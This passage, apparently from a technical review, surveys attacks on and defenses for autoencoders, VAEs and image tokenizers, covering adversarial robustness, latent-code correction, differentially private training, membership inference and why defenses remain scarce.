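The rise in PSNR means the squared error fell by about 16% on COCO and 20% on ImageNet. Perceptual distance got slightly worse, from 0.14 to 0.15 on COCO and from 0.15 to 0.16 on ImageNet, so the images may have lost a little fine detail. Without the originality loss, PSNR on COCO rose further, to 26.55, but FID worsened to 15.46. A diffusion model trained for ten passes through ImageNet produced images of about the same quality with either encoder (FID 91.5 and 91.3), although both were far from good after such brief training.

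Lee and colleagues also tested Nightshade, an attack that poisons training images so that, for example, a model asked for a cake draws a car. Diffusion models fine-tuned with the new encoder resisted it, even when the poisoned images were altered by up to 15/255, nearly twice the training budget.

This robustness hurts photograph owners because it removes the protection that PhotoGuard and similar tools provide. The editing test had only 100 images, but the gains are large. The results cover only existing tools. An attacker with the published weights could compute new patterns against the robust encoder itself, and this kind of attack did the most damage to fine-tuned tokenizers.

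### Repairing the code after encoding

Kuzina and colleagues corrected the latent code without changing the autoencoder. They reasoned that an altered image still looks like the original, so a code that fits the altered image well should be close to the original's code. The attack makes the encoder return a different code that fits the image poorly, so the defender can search for a better one.

For an altered input $x_a$, the method gives every code an energy:

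$$U(z)=-\ln p(x_a|z)-\ln p(z)$$

The energy is low if the code decodes to something close to the input and is likely under the prior. For example, suppose a decoder outputs its one-number code unchanged, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an attacker changes the input from 1 to 1.05 so that the encoder returns a code of 4. Ignoring constants, the energy is about 443 at a code of 4 and about 0.6 at a code of 1. It is lowest at about 1.04, so a search that lowers the energy recovers almost the right code.

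The search uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the code as a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is the energy:

1. Encode the input and use the resulting code as the starting point.
2. Give the code a random momentum.
3. Move it through a series of small steps, in which the slope of the energy changes the momentum and the momentum changes the code.
4. Compare the total energy, which is $U(z)$ plus half the squared momentum, before and after the move. If it rose by $\Delta H$, accept the new code with probability $e^{-\Delta H}$ and otherwise keep the old one. If it fell, always accept.
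5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then pass the code to the decoder.

After enough repetitions, the code is a random sample from the true posterior, the distribution of codes that the decoder and prior imply for the input. Kuzina and colleagues bounded the distance between the corrected codes and the codes the encoder gives the original image by the sum of three errors. The first comes from stopping the search early and shrinks with more steps. The second comes from the difference between the true posteriors of the original and altered images, and becomes negligible as the alteration shrinks towards zero. The third is the encoder's ordinary inaccuracy, which is unrelated to the attack. The guarantee on the second error holds only for extremely small changes, but the tests allowed changes of up to 0.1 or 0.2 per pixel, or about 26 to 51 levels on a 0 to 255 scale.

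The table shows results for plain VAEs at a limit of 0.1. The similarity score compares reconstructions before and after an attack on the encoder. The accuracy figures are for a classifier that takes the codes as input, and the attack in the last column targets that classifier.

| Dataset | Similarity, uncorrected → corrected | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 → 0.88 | 90% → 76% | 8% → 25% |
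| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 → 0.66 | 78% → 56% | 0% → 14% |
| Coloured digits | 0.36 → 0.96 | 100% → 42% | 4% → 16% |

The correction protected reconstructions much better than classifications. It also lowered the reconstruction error on unaltered images, from 578.7 to 478.1 on MNIST, which supports the researchers' claim that the defense does not harm ordinary use. But the classifier became much less accurate on unaltered images, probably because it was trained on the encoder's codes, which the correction changes. A developer who uses the codes for another task would have to retrain that task's model or accept lower accuracy.

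The method requires no retraining of the autoencoder, but it makes each use much slower because every round needs several gradients through the decoder. The researchers tried 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds. The method also does not work directly on discrete tokenizers, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs codes that can change smoothly.

### An attacker who knows about the correction

In their main tests, Kuzina and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the correction, arguing that this was reasonable because the correction uses the decoder, which an attacker may not have. They also tried an attack that took the correction into account, and found the reconstruction much harder to damage. They suggested that the randomness of the search helps the defender.

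Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues repeated this kind of test with GRILL, the attack that multiplies the output distortion by the distortion at intermediate layers. They included the correction in the system under attack, so the optimizer maximized the damage that remained after correction. The table shows how much more distortion GRILL caused than the strongest earlier attack, which was also optimized against the corrected system.

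| Model | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 38% to 57% | Up to 102% |
| $\beta$-VAE | About none | Up to 78% |
| TC-VAE | Up to 13% | Up to 35% |
| DiffAE | 14% to 16% | Up to 15% |
| MAE | About none | None |

These percentages compare two attacks, so they do not measure how much protection the correction gives. For example, if the earlier attack causes a distortion of 10 on an undefended model and 3 on a corrected one, an attack that is 102% stronger on the corrected model causes about 6, which is still less than 10. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also found less distortion overall when the correction was running.

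GRILL's gains undermine the conclusion that the correction is hard to attack even for someone who knows about it, because part of the difficulty came from weak attacks. On $\beta$-VAE, the earlier attacks matched GRILL when the correction was absent but did much worse than GRILL when it was present, so the correction seems to have hidden useful gradients from them as well as repairing codes. The researchers attribute this to the correction acting on the latent code, which suppresses attacks that rely on that code, while GRILL still gets a signal from earlier layers.

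The results are consistent with the idea behind the correction, that moving a code towards a better explanation of the image reduces the damage. They are also consistent with the mathematical bound, which applies to changes far smaller than those in the experiments. On MAE, GRILL does not improve on the earlier attack, but this is not evidence of a strong defense. The researchers say the correction works less well on MAE because the model's codes are deterministic.

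GRILL's advantage may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the strongest earlier attack on the undefended models and did not repeat the comparison with the correction running. However, they tested only universal patterns. An attacker who computes a separate pattern for each image has more freedom, so the damage measured on corrected models is a lower limit on what an informed attacker could do.

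## Defenses against privacy leakage

A developer can limit how much any single record influences an autoencoder by adding random noise during training. With enough noise, training satisfies differential privacy, which limits every possible membership attack. In most published experiments, noise that strong made VAEs produce blurry or useless output. Weaker noise often stopped the attacks tested, but its guarantee was too loose to rule out a better attack. Dropout and larger training sets can also weaken attacks, but without any guarantee.

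### What epsilon promises

Take two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the training procedure, which is partly random. Training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, often about one divided by the number of records. This epsilon is unrelated to the perturbation budget written with the same symbol.

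The definition limits the TPR of any membership attack to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its FPR, plus $\delta$. The condition also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, which gives a second limit that matters at large $\varepsilon$. The table's values take $\delta$ as zero.

| Epsilon | Most that one record can change the odds | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1-fold | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 2.7% |
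| 3 | 20-fold | 20% |
| 10 | 22,000-fold | Over 99.99% |
| 350 | $10^{152}$-fold | 100% |

Under differential privacy with an epsilon of 1, an attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 73% sure that a record was in the training data. At an epsilon of 350, that limit is so close to 100% that the guarantee offers no practical protection.

A successful attack can put a lower bound on a model's epsilon. The basic attack on synthetic gene data had a true positive rate of 38.4% at a false positive rate of 1%, so the VAE's training cannot have satisfied differential privacy with an epsilon below about 3.6. A failed attack gives no such bound, since a different attack might succeed. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) names similarity metrics as the other common privacy mechanism for synthetic data, besides differential privacy, but van den Burg and Williams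 found that such similarity is a poor indicator of memorization.

Differential privacy's guarantee applies to one record at a time. An epsilon of 0.1 for a single record grows to as much as 10 for a group of 100. A regulator testing whether a model was trained on a whole collection could succeed even if the model protects each record well.

### Clipping, noise and the budget

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training in four steps:

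1. Draw a random batch, giving every record the same small chance $q$ of being in it.
2. Compute the gradient for each record separately. If it is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size $B$.
4. Update the weights and add the cost of this step to the running total of epsilon. Stop when the total reaches the budget.

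In one formula, the noisy gradient is

$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Clipping keeps any record from adding more than $C$ to the sum, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) tracks the total privacy loss with Rényi accounting, which gives a tighter bound than adding up the epsilons of all steps.

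The noise is large compared with the gradient. With $C=1$, $\sigma=1$ and a batch of 100, the noise added to each coordinate of the average gradient has a standard deviation of 0.01. In a network with a million weights, the noise vector has a norm of about 10, while the average gradient has a norm of at most 1. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step, so it partly cancels out over time.

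A rule that Takahashi, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Variational Autoencoders with Term-wise Gradient Aggregation*, use for $T$ training steps shows what a budget costs:

$$\sigma\ge c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Halving epsilon doubles the noise, and so does training for four times as many steps. Doubling the dataset at the same batch size halves $q$ and therefore the noise, so private training is hardest on small datasets, which also tend to leak most.

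*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that this procedure makes the final weights themselves private. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even against an attacker with white-box access, and it extends to anything computed from the weights, including synthetic records.

### Why VAEs suffer under noise

In a GAN, the noise added to gradients for privacy can often be limited to the discriminator, because it is the only network that trains directly on real records. In a VAE, the encoder and decoder normally both train on noisy gradients, so the decoder has to learn to decode the outputs of an encoder that is changing erratically.

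*No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues, 2026) compared a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, each trained on only 100 handwritten digits. The table shows the FID (lower is better) of the generated images.

| Noise level | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 109 | 62 | 109 |
| 0.4 | 169 | 95 | 183 |

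The VAE produced the best images without noise, but their quality dropped the most when noise was added. Its FID was still no worse than the diffusion model's at either noise level, so "more fragile" here mainly means that its quality fell more steeply from a better start. The difference was clearer when classifiers were trained on the generated digits. A classifier trained on the VAE's digits was about 60% accurate without noise and about 15% accurate at higher noise levels, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With the GAN's digits, accuracy rose from 40% to about 50%, because the noise stopped the GAN from producing the same few images repeatedly.

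These comparisons hold the noise level equal but not epsilon, which also depends on the batch size and the number of steps. They use 100 training images, a setting where private training performs close to its worst.

Noise can also cause posterior collapse. If noisy training makes the codes unreliable, the decoder learns to ignore them, and the encoder then maps every input to the same distribution, which avoids the KL penalty. The decoder returns much the same output whatever the input, so an attacker can infer little about membership from the reconstruction error, but the model is useless.

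VAEs can collapse without privacy noise, and according to *λ-VAE* (2026), this happens to some degree in most practical training. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived that, in ordinary training, a VAE collapses if the decoder's assumed output variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. For example, if the data have variance 4 in the direction where they vary most, a decoder with variance 1 uses its code, but a decoder with variance 5 ignores it. This threshold has no term for gradient noise, so it can't predict how much noise will make a private VAE collapse.

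### Faces and motion data under attack

Bernau, Robl and Kerschbaum (2022), in *Assessing Differentially Private Variational Autoencoders under Membership Inference*, ran the reconstruction attack of Hilprecht and colleagues against VAEs trained with differential privacy. They measured the attack by its average precision, the share of flagged records that are training records, averaged over all thresholds. Random guessing scores 0.5 because half of the candidates were training records.

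One dataset held photographs of the 20 people (1,906 images) or 50 people (2,773 images) with the most pictures in a public face collection. Training used half of the images. The other dataset held 70,610 measurements from phone motion sensors, recorded during activities such as walking, jogging and sitting. Without a defense, the attack had a precision of 1.0 on faces and 0.52 on motion data.

Bernau and colleagues attribute the gap to the motion dataset's larger size, fewer and more balanced classes, and ambiguous measurements, which lead the VAE to learn general trends instead of exact values. They also tried the attack from *GAN-Leaks* on both datasets, and it was weaker throughout.

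To judge what noise costs, they trained a classifier on each VAE's generated data and tested it on real data. These are the results for faces with noise on the gradients:

| Epsilon | Attack precision | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About $10^8$ | Up to 0.75 | 52% |
| About $10^5$ | Up to 0.6 | 31% |
| About 350 | Not listed | Posterior collapse, so the classifier always named the most common person |

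A classifier trained on real photographs was 78% accurate with 20 people and 66% accurate with 50. Always naming the most photographed person would be right about 28% and 19% of the time, respectively, so 31% is a poor result. At that accuracy, the attack's precision was 0.6 and epsilon was near 100,000, which is too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The VAE collapsed long before epsilon was low enough to provide one.

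On motion data, the attack did little better than guessing even without noise, and the smallest amount of noise reduced it to guessing. The classifier's accuracy was 71% without noise and fell only slightly as noise increased. At an epsilon of about 16, the classifier could still recognize sitting and standing but could no longer distinguish the four kinds of movement.

### Where to add the noise

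Bernau and colleagues also compared gradient noise with two ways of adding noise to the records. The simpler one adds Laplace noise directly to each record, then trains an ordinary VAE on the noisy copies. This suits people who don't trust the developer with their raw data. But the privacy loss adds up over every pixel block or measurement, and on face images the total epsilon was in the hundreds of thousands even at the strongest noise level.

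In the other method, a separate VAE adds the noise. Its encoder keeps the mean of each code number between −3 and 3 and its standard deviation above a chosen minimum $\sigma$. Decoding the noisy code gives an altered record, with

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the mean codes of two records.

| Noise goes on | Faces | Motion data |
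|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The attack weakens steadily, but accuracy falls proportionally faster | The attack is at chance and accuracy falls slightly |
| Records | The attack barely weakens until the images are poor | The attack is at chance, and accuracy rises slightly and then drops sharply |
| Codes of a separate VAE | The attack weakens and accuracy rises | The attack is mostly near chance and accuracy drops sharply |

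Adding noise to the records did not protect face images because it made all images harder to reconstruct without closing the gap in reconstruction error between training and test images. Adding noise to the gradients closes that gap directly.

The separate VAE had the best trade-off, but its results on faces need careful interpretation. Accuracy rose with more noise because the VAE kept the main facial features and turned the background grey, which made the classifier's task easier. At $\sigma=100$, the noise is more than 30 times as large as any mean the encoder can produce, so the output can contain almost no detail from an individual photograph. The formula also treats the encoder as fixed, so if the VAE was trained on the same sensitive records, the guarantee does not cover what its weights learned from them.

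### Loss terms that cover a whole batch

Clipping works only if each record affects one gradient. An ordinary VAE meets this condition because its reconstruction error and KL penalty can be computed separately for each record. Some VAEs don't meet it because they add a penalty that compares the distribution of all the codes in a batch with the prior. The total correlation penalty that Willetts and colleagues used for robustness also depends on the distribution of many codes together.

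Takahashi and colleagues showed that a loss term computed across the whole batch raises the largest possible effect of one record from $C$ to $BC$, because changing one record alters all $B$ gradients in the batch. The developer must then add $B$ times as much noise to keep the same privacy guarantee. If the developer overlooks this, the images are better, but the model does not meet its stated guarantee.

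Their remedy handles the two kinds of loss separately:

1. Clip the gradient of each record's own loss to length $C_1$.
2. Split the batch into $b$ groups with no records in common, compute the batch penalty within each group, and clip each group's gradient to $C_2$.
3. Add noise to each of the two sums, using half the privacy budget for each, and combine them.

Changing one record now affects only that record's gradient and its group's gradient. The noise in the averaged gradient falls from about $C\sigma$ to about $2(C_1/B+C_2/b)\sigma$. With 256 records, 16 groups and every clipping limit equal to 1, this is about $0.13\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$. However, the batch penalty is less accurate because each group has only 16 records.

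On clothing images, the method produced sparser codes than private training without the penalty, but not as sparse as those of a non-private VAE. Takahashi and colleagues found it hard to improve the likelihood of the data at the same time. On 400 points arranged in four spirals, the reconstructions and codes formed clearer clusters. They ran no membership attacks, but their privacy guarantee covers all the weights, so it holds whatever access an attacker has to the model, with its strength set by the chosen epsilon.

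### Keeping the encoder secret

A developer who only wants to publish synthetic records needs to release only the decoder. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DP²-VAE*, used this to train the encoders without noise:

1. Split the private data into 2,500 subsets and train a separate encoder on each, along with a temporary decoder that the developer discards.
2. Start a new decoder with random weights. At each step, pick one encoder and its subset at random, update the encoder normally, and update the decoder with a clipped, noisy gradient.

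One record can change its subset's encoder and, through it, every gradient in the batch. The method therefore clips the batch's average gradient instead of each record's gradient, so averaging no longer dilutes the noise. Splitting the data into subsets compensates for this, because a record affects training only when its subset is used, which happens once in 2,500 steps on average. If the researchers used all 60,000 MNIST training images, each encoder was trained on only 24.

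At an epsilon of 10 on MNIST, the FID was 134.3, worse than the 55.6 achieved by the best of seven rival methods. A classifier trained on the generated digits was still 81.2% accurate, close to the best rival's 83.2%, while one trained on real digits reached 99.3%.

The guarantee covers the decoder's weights and samples but not the encoders. The reconstruction attack needs an encoder, so the guarantee does not protect against it if one leaks. Jiang and colleagues state that the privacy analysis in the first version of their paper was wrong.

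Adding noise only to the decoder does not always prevent leakage. Gulati, Groß and Wunder (2025) tested this defense in *ALIGN-FL* without pretrained encoders. The decoder could not generate coherent samples of the sensitive data, but reconstructions through the full VAE contained traces that resembled unusual training records.

### Limiting how far the decoder can stretch a code

Groß and Wunder (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation via Lipschitz-Regularised Variational Autoencoders*, tried to avoid gradient noise. They limited the decoder's Lipschitz constant to $L$, so that nearby codes give similar outputs. The encoder then either places an unusual record's code among those of common records, and the decoder reconstructs the record badly, or places it far from the origin, where random sampling rarely reaches.

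The developer adds the decoder's Gaussian output noise to samples before releasing them. Unlike the guarantee in DP-SGD, the resulting privacy guarantee does not weaken with longer training. It covers the noisy samples, not the decoder's weights, and assumes that the encoder matches the decoder exactly.

Groß and Wunder trained VAEs on 9,999 digits and one white image. The ordinary VAE reproduced the white image, while the Lipschitz-limited VAE and one trained with DP-SGD did not. DP-SGD blocked the Monte Carlo attack better than the Lipschitz limit did, but it produced much worse digits. The Lipschitz-limited VAE was trained with a penalty that encourages a small Lipschitz constant without enforcing it everywhere, so it did not strictly meet the condition of the proof.

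Gulati and colleagues, who include both researchers, later found that the 2023 argument protects only a single release. Their corrected bound on total epsilon for $T$ rounds of releasing $n$ samples is $2Tn\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}$, where $\varepsilon_1$ grows with $L$ and the size of the data. Their experiment used ten rounds and 5,000 samples, so the factor $2Tn$ is 100,000. Keeping total epsilon at 10 would require $\varepsilon_1$ to be about $10^{-8}$, and a decoder with $L$ small enough for that would give almost the same output for every code. Gulati and colleagues describe a formal guarantee for Lipschitz-limited models as an open challenge.

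A Lipschitz penalty reduced image quality less than DP-SGD in an experiment where five participants with different digits each sent a decoder to a server, which trained a shared model on generated samples. The FID (lower is better) was 82 without protection, 98 with the penalty and 174 with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 10. Accuracy in recognizing digits from the shared model's codes was 74%, 63% and 52%, respectively. These figures don't show that the penalty gives the same protection with less loss of quality, because only DP-SGD had a usable epsilon.

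| Design | What the guarantee covers | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Term-wise noise on the whole VAE | All weights and everything computed from them | Nobody |
| DP²-VAE | The decoder's weights and samples | Anyone who obtains an encoder |
| Lipschitz-limited decoder | Noisy samples, under the proof's assumptions | Anyone who sees the decoder's weights or its outputs without noise |

### Freezing parts of diffusion training

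Recent work on private image generation increasingly uses diffusion models instead of VAEs, according to *From Easy to Hard++*. For latent diffusion models, a newer defense aims to stop membership attacks on the diffusion network without a formal guarantee. Guo, Han and Wu (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing*, published in September, start from the observation that a diffusion network memorizes different records at different noise levels. Their method withholds some records at some levels:

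1. Divide the training data into ten subsets.
2. Train normally for five passes and record how far the loss falls for each subset at each noise level. A large fall suggests a higher risk of memorization.
3. At each noise level, choose three of the ten subsets to freeze, favouring those with the largest falls.
4. During the main training, skip the loss for every frozen combination of subset and noise level.

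The method provides no differential privacy guarantee (epsilon) because the network still trains on each record at most of the noise levels, and nothing limits how much a record can change the weights at those levels.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a diffusion model that works on pixels. One attack uses the network's noise-prediction errors, and the stronger one uses its weight gradients.

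| Defense | FID | AUC, error attack | AUC, gradient attack | TPR at 1% FPR, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 0.789 | 0.858 | 23.9% |
| Adaptive freezing | 17.7 | 0.524 | 0.622 | 3.4% |
| DP-SGD | 22.1 | 0.538 | 0.745 | 9.1% |
| Weight decay | 27.2 | 0.504 | 0.559 | 1.4% |
| Training on filtered synthetic images | 55.2 | 0.505 | 0.548 | 1.3% |

Freezing cut the gradient attack's true positive rate by a factor of seven without lowering image quality. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, blocked the attacks better but reduced image quality. Training with freezing took 2.4 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as DP-SGD.

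As a control, Guo and colleagues froze the same share of noise levels at random for each record. This gave images of similar quality but weaker protection, so choosing what to freeze helps. The choice is still imprecise, because the correlation between the drop in a record's loss and the success of an attack on it was only 0.23.

They also tested an attacker who knew which combinations were frozen and used only the others. On the defended model, this adaptive attack did better than the ordinary gradient attack, but worse than the ordinary attack did on the undefended model. A stronger adaptive attack could recover more.

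The method also reduced attack success on latent diffusion models that the researchers trained themselves. On Stable Diffusion 3, fine-tuned on everyday photographs, the gradient attack's AUC fell only from 0.682 to 0.653, and the error attacks were near chance even without the defense. Freezing changes only the diffusion network's training, so an attacker can still run the reconstruction attack on the autoencoder if it was trained on the same private images.

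## Why defenses have been studied so little

Published attacks on autoencoders outnumber published defenses, and in 2026 researchers still describe parts of the subject as neglected. The best-documented reason is that researchers fear a defense will spoil the reconstructions. They have also had trouble defining success without labels, relied on weak attacks, studied privacy and robustness separately, and turned to other kinds of model. Each of these is documented, but their link to the shortage of defenses is an inference.

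### What the surveys found

A 2021 survey by Sun and colleagues covers five papers on attacks that alter the input or latent code of a VAE or other autoencoder. One attack makes the input meaningless while keeping the output close to the original. Another targets network anomaly detectors and keeps the encoder's random noise small so it doesn't spoil the attack. A sixth paper describes an attack that plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model output an image the attacker chose. At least three of the survey's six membership inference papers attacked a VAE or a model that contains one.

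The survey describes two VAE-specific defenses against these nine or more attacks. The first is the total correlation penalty of Willetts and colleagues. The second, double backpropagation, adds to the training loss the derivatives of the reconstruction with respect to the input, so the network learns to react less to small input changes. Both protect against altered inputs but not against privacy attacks. All five methods for differentially private training that the survey describes are for GANs.

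The survey makes the gap look somewhat larger than it was because it leaves out two defenses from 2020, the smooth encoder of Cemgil and colleagues and the private VAE training of Takahashi and colleagues.

*Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) reviews 86 papers on attacks against models that learn without labels. Its search ended in August 2022. The table compares the two kinds of model that appeared most often.

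| | Autoencoders | GANs |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 25 | 42 |
| Share on altered inputs or codes | 60% | 10% |
| Share on inferring or extracting information | 16% | 33% |
| Papers that implement differential privacy without testing a specific attack | 1 | 17 |

The only private autoencoder is a hybrid with a GAN, so it appears in both columns. At least eight of the 25 autoencoder papers present an attack but no defense against it. The review included only papers that cover attacks, so it may have missed some work on robust training.

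More recent papers describe a similar gap. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues write that the robustness of autoencoders has received less attention than that of classifiers, and Loughzali and colleagues call attacks through medical tokenizers "largely unstudied". These claims need some caution, because a paper looks more original when its topic seems neglected. Lee and colleagues present their 2025 method as the first adversarial training designed for VAEs, but Cemgil and colleagues had trained encoders on altered images in 2020, and Lu and Chen had trained a decoder on altered codes in 2023.

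The gap is closing in some areas. Bhagwatkar and colleagues published an attack on image tokenizers together with a defense in February 2026, and by November Loughzali and colleagues had tested six defenses, none of which fixed every failure. Guarantees for VAEs have also improved. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) introduces CIVET, a method that calculates a limit on the worst error over a region of inputs, so that training can lower this limit directly.

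### The fear of worse reconstructions

Lee and colleagues say that researchers overlooked adversarial training for generative models because they expected it to reduce image quality. They also say that such training is hard to optimize and that developers of generative models have traditionally cared more about quality and variety than robustness. This is the only explicit account of researchers' motives in the papers reviewed here, and it is one group's impression. The work Lee and colleagues cite for the trade-off between robustness and quality concerns classifiers.

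The fear that defenses reduce quality has some basis. Mohus and Li list a loss of quality or accuracy as a drawback of adversarial training, differential privacy and dropout for autoencoders. Bernau and colleagues rarely found a good balance between privacy and accuracy in VAEs. This loss affects an autoencoder's main purpose. A slightly blurrier decoder blurs every image it produces, whereas a classifier that loses two points of accuracy still labels most images correctly.

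However, defenses don't always reduce image quality. Lee and colleagues' own encoder reconstructed unaltered images better than the original on most measures, and Sun and colleagues report that double backpropagation made autoencoders much more robust without worsening reconstruction. Private GANs also produce worse images, yet researchers built many of them. Fear of lower quality may explain why developers hesitate to use a defense, but it doesn't explain why researchers studied the same trade-off so much more often in GANs.

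When an autoencoder is part of a larger system, a defense must also keep its codes nearly unchanged, as Lee and colleagues' originality loss does, so that existing diffusion networks can still use them. This makes a defense harder to design, though no one has shown that it discouraged researchers.

### Measuring success without labels

An autoencoder returns no label that an attack could flip, so researchers have measured success in many ways. The autoencoder papers in Mohus and Li's review use structural similarity, signal-to-noise ratio, squared error, the VAE's training objective and the area under a distortion curve, among others. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues note that attacks on autoencoders maximize Euclidean distance, Wasserstein distance (the work needed to turn one distribution into another) or cosine similarity, depending on the model.

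The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about a defense. If a defense makes the decoder return the same grey image for every input, the distance between the reconstructions of an original and an altered image is zero, which looks like perfect robustness. But the distance between the reconstruction and the original image is large, because the model no longer reconstructs its input. A study that reports only the first distance cannot be compared with one that reports only the second.

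Labels don't fully solve this problem. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) studied model inversion, in which an attacker uses a classifier's weights to reconstruct recognizable faces of the people it learned to identify. They measured success by how often a separate classifier identified the right person. For one target model, an ordinary classifier did so in 43% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained one did so in 90% of the same images.

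The lack of labels is therefore a better explanation for why results are hard to compare than for why defenses are rare. Attackers also lack labels, so they choose a distance to maximize. Defenders can choose a distance too, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did when they fine-tuned tokenizers without labels. Membership inference has a clear definition of success, because each record either was or was not in the training data, yet private VAEs are still uncommon.

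### Weak attacks and false reassurance

Developers have little reason to defend a model that seems safe, and early studies concluded that autoencoders were harder to attack than classifiers. The GRILL experiments later showed that some models had seemed more robust than they were because the attacks used to test them were weak.

The privacy literature also contained some false reassurance. In their survey, Sun and colleagues write that stealing private information through a VAE's encoder is almost impossible because the codes are so random. But the reconstruction attack of Hilprecht and colleagues, which the survey also covers, had overcome this randomness two years earlier.

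Smith and colleagues measured how much leakage a weak attack can miss, though they studied classifiers rather than autoencoders. They replaced the loss function of a standard model inversion attack and multiplied its learning rate by ten. Under the standard attack, a defense called NegLS seemed to cut the share of recognizable faces from 82% to 11%. Under the strongest version of the attack on each model, the share was 97% without the defense and 69% with it. Most of the apparent protection came from the standard attack getting stuck.

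Weak attacks probably made it seem less urgent to defend against altered inputs, even though papers from 2017 and 2018 had shown that attackers could change what an autoencoder reconstructs. Weak attacks may also have made some defenses appear to work, giving researchers less reason to look for better ones. But they can't explain the small number of privacy defenses, because the first membership inference attacks on VAEs were already strong.

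### Two fields with different attackers

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) observed in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that researchers usually study security and privacy separately, and that defenses typically address only one of them. Rigaki and Garcia (2020) found in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* that privacy had received less attention than security. The vast majority of the attack papers they reviewed concerned supervised learning, so few dealt with autoencoders.

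The two fields also assume different attackers. Studies of altered inputs usually assume the attacker has the encoder's weights, while some membership attacks need only generated samples. Withholding the encoder stops the ordinary reconstruction attack and makes latent-space attacks harder, but a developer who publishes the autoencoder for others to build on cannot do this. Mohus and Li warn that a defense tested against attackers with one level of access may not work against those with another.

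This separation helps explain why few people test a defense against both kinds of attack. It doesn't explain well why there are so few defenses of each kind, because the same separation existed for classifiers, and researchers still developed many defenses for them.

### When robust training increases the privacy leak

Song and colleagues tested whether making a classifier robust exposes its training data. They ran membership attacks on models trained with six defenses against altered inputs, three that train on altered images and three that train on a calculated worst case. All six defenses increased how much the models leaked about their training data.

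The attack's advantage is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%. Robust training raised this advantage by a factor of up to 4.5 on a dataset of faces, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on clothing images. For example, if an attack on an ordinary classifier were 55% accurate, its advantage would be 10%. A 4.5-fold increase would raise that to 45%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 72.5%.

Song and colleagues explain that robust training makes a model give the same answer throughout a small region around each training record. The model learns this only for the training records, so each one has more influence on the weights. One robust CIFAR-10 classifier was 99% accurate on training images and 87% on test images, a gap of 12 points, compared with 5 points for an ordinary classifier. Two of the attacks also used the model's predictions on altered copies of a record or its guaranteed worst-case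 predictions, and these worked better than attacks that used only the original record.

Robustness does not always reduce privacy. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) proves that, for a simple linear classifier, adversarial training can widen or narrow the gap between training and test loss, which determines how well membership attacks work. Which happens depends on the size of the alterations used in training and the number of training records. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also showed both outcomes.

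According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), classifiers trained privately with DP-SGD tend to be less robust, because clipping and noise slow training and make the boundaries between classes less smooth. But *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites work showing that private models can also be robust.

Adversarial training and differential privacy are difficult to combine. Adversarial training creates several altered copies of each record, and the developer has to count the privacy loss from all of them. *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) reports that adding differential privacy to adversarial training cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 50.9% to 20.4%. The paper's own method, which concentrates on the records most at risk, lowered privacy leakage by 8% on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy, but it does not replace a formal privacy guarantee.

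Smith and colleagues also found a link between robustness and model inversion. When the attacks were stronger and an adversarially trained classifier evaluated the reconstructions, the more robust face classifiers generally leaked more recognizable faces. One explanation is that robust models rely on features that people can see, which makes their reconstructions recognizable. This leak differs from membership inference because a reconstruction can reveal what a person looks like without showing which photographs were in the training data.

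No published study appears to measure membership leakage from an autoencoder before and after adversarial training. The classifier results suggest a risk but can't show whether it applies to autoencoders. An autoencoder trained to rebuild each record accurately from many altered copies might memorize that record more strongly. But Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their encoder on each image only once, which leaves less opportunity to memorize it.

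The closest evidence is that increasing $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, made some VAEs more robust to altered inputs and made others memorize more training data. No one has shown both effects in one model.

### The move to diffusion models

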